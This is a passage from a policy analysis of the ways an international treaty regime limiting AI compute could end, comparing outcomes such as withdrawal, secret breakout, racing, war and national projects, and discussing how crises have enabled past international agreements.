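**Planned relaxation** should be better than having had no regime on almost any view that takes the danger seriously. The world gets the same AI later, with better safety methods and without a race. If the members misjudged their tests, they could still lose control of the AI, but they would have had more time to prepare.

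**Lawful withdrawal** soon after the regime begins would leave a world much like one that never had a regime, but with somewhat better information about everyone's chips. The members would have lost only a little growth and perhaps gained some safety research. Withdrawal after ten years of building data centres is more dangerous because it may start the fast race described earlier.

If inspectors find a **secret breakout** early and the members shut it down, the regime may survive with stronger inspections, which is better than having had no regime. If the breakout succeeds, the result is probably worse than having had no regime, at least for anyone who fears a dictatorship, because a cheater under a strict halt would lack the close rivals it would otherwise have had.

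**Open racing** is the hardest exit to judge. The pessimist may still prefer it to having had no regime because of the extra years, but the optimist would likely consider it worse, particularly if chips have piled up. Freezing chip production would improve this exit more than it would improve any other exit.

**Destruction of compute** is better than having had no regime only for someone who thinks loss of control is likely. For an optimist who puts that risk at 10% in an unrestrained race, it would destroy much of the economy to prevent something that probably wouldn't have happened.

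**War** is worse than having had no regime, by nearly any estimate. But states might also fight over AI without a regime, so only the risk the regime adds counts against it. A deal that raises the chance of war in one crisis year but lowers it in nine quiet years could reduce the total risk.

**Survival in name only** resembles the baseline if the limits have merely eroded, though honest members may not realise that they have. A captured regime is worse than the baseline. A permanent halt is also worse in the optimist's view, but probably better in the pessimist's.

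### Fallbacks

The members won't necessarily enter an all-out race after a collapse. Barnett and Scher rate four ways the world might handle advanced AI. Light-Touch, in which governments mostly leave the companies alone, is the closest of the four to having no regime.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
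| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light-Touch does badly on misuse because companies would probably release very capable models openly, and terrorists could use them to develop biological weapons. Barnett and Scher doubt that investing in defences would solve this, since some of these weapons are much easier to use than to defend against. They also see no credible way for Light-Touch to last, because governments will step in once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. The baseline would therefore eventually turn into one of the other scenarios.

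A collapse into **mutual deterrence**, which Barnett and Scher call Threat of Sabotage, would lower two of the four risks relative to Light-Touch but raise the risk of war. The right level of security would be awkward to maintain, because laboratories must stay visible and vulnerable to rival states while keeping their models from terrorists. A failed regime would make deterrence easier at first, because each side would know where the other's data centres were, but this advantage would fade as both sides moved or fortified them. Barnett and Scher suggest promises of non-aggression and shared benefits as possible ways back to an agreement.

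A **national project** looks like a worse fallback. By the same ratings, it would reduce only the risk of misuse. It would raise the risks of war and lock-in, and leave loss of control as likely as before. Barnett and Scher list seven things the United States would have to do: keep its lead, stop its models from spreading to terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits on hardware or software, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into dominance, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of going well, all seven would go well 21% of the time. The chances aren't independent, since a large lead would help with several of them, but the United States might not have one after a deal that let China catch up.

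If one member left, the others could keep the limits as a **smaller coalition**. This would work best if the leaver were a minor power. A coalition that included the makers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines could stop such a country from expanding much. It couldn't contain the United States or China this way, because either would already have enough data centres to race. If one of them left, the remaining members would have to race, sabotage it or accept falling behind.

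Each country could also keep **limits on its own companies**. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for this in August 2026. As Hamamoto describes them, a government might require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for open safety research, or let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Lifland's 45% for Plan C+ suggests that domestic regulation would be much better than racing. Kokotajlo argues that slowing American companies would also slow China's, but this depends on China being behind. After ten years of shared research, China might not be behind, so domestic limits are probably a better option before a deal than after one fails.

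Barnett and Scher prefer that governments build an Off Switch before agreeing on whether to use it. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the danger of losing control of AI should want one, because the same tools would help against terrorism and other disruption. A country that had built the tools for a failed regime could keep many of them for the next attempt.

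### When a crisis helps

Some failures might make the next agreement easier. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that competition between the United States and China currently makes binding coordination on AI almost impossible. They think that may change only when the harm from doing nothing has become too great to ignore. A sufficiently visible disaster weakens the people who normally block action and gives governments a new reason to cooperate.

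For example, within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states had adopted international conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping each other respond. Negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already published on both subjects. The financial crisis of 2007–08 similarly led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III banking rules. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, countries strengthened their cyber authorities and became clearer about what states shouldn't do in cyberspace. The response to COVID-19 was much more disjointed.

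Wilkinson and colleagues say the result depends on four things: whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone's authority to act is accepted, whether institutions for coordination already exist, and whether the main players' interests align. The opportunity to act also closes quickly as attention moves on. They recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, agree on red lines, give their AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and set up private channels between officials and experts. They acknowledge that these steps don't guarantee good rules, but a crisis without preparation tends to produce bad ones.

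An exposed breakout might be the most useful failure, because everyone could see what had happened while the inspectors and the council were still in place. Gradual erosion gives nobody a clear moment to act. A war causes alarm but destroys the channels governments would use to cooperate, and a successful breakout may leave no one able to respond.

The possibility of a second attempt also changes the risk test. If $r$ is the chance that a collapse leads to a new regime that succeeds, the risk after a collapse is $rg + (1-r)c$. With the pessimist's figures, this risk falls below the baseline's 80% once $r$ exceeds 12.5%. With the optimist's figures, a 30% chance of a successful second attempt lowers the risk after a collapse from 40% to about 29%, and the first regime still needs a 70% chance of success to pass the test.

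This calculation overstates the regime's value if a world without one would have had its own crisis. That world would probably have more AI accidents, and one of them might frighten governments into a first treaty stronger than the one they would have signed years earlier. In that case, the failed regime is better than none only if its inspectors, draft rules and working relationships improve the later response by more than its overhang worsens the crisis.
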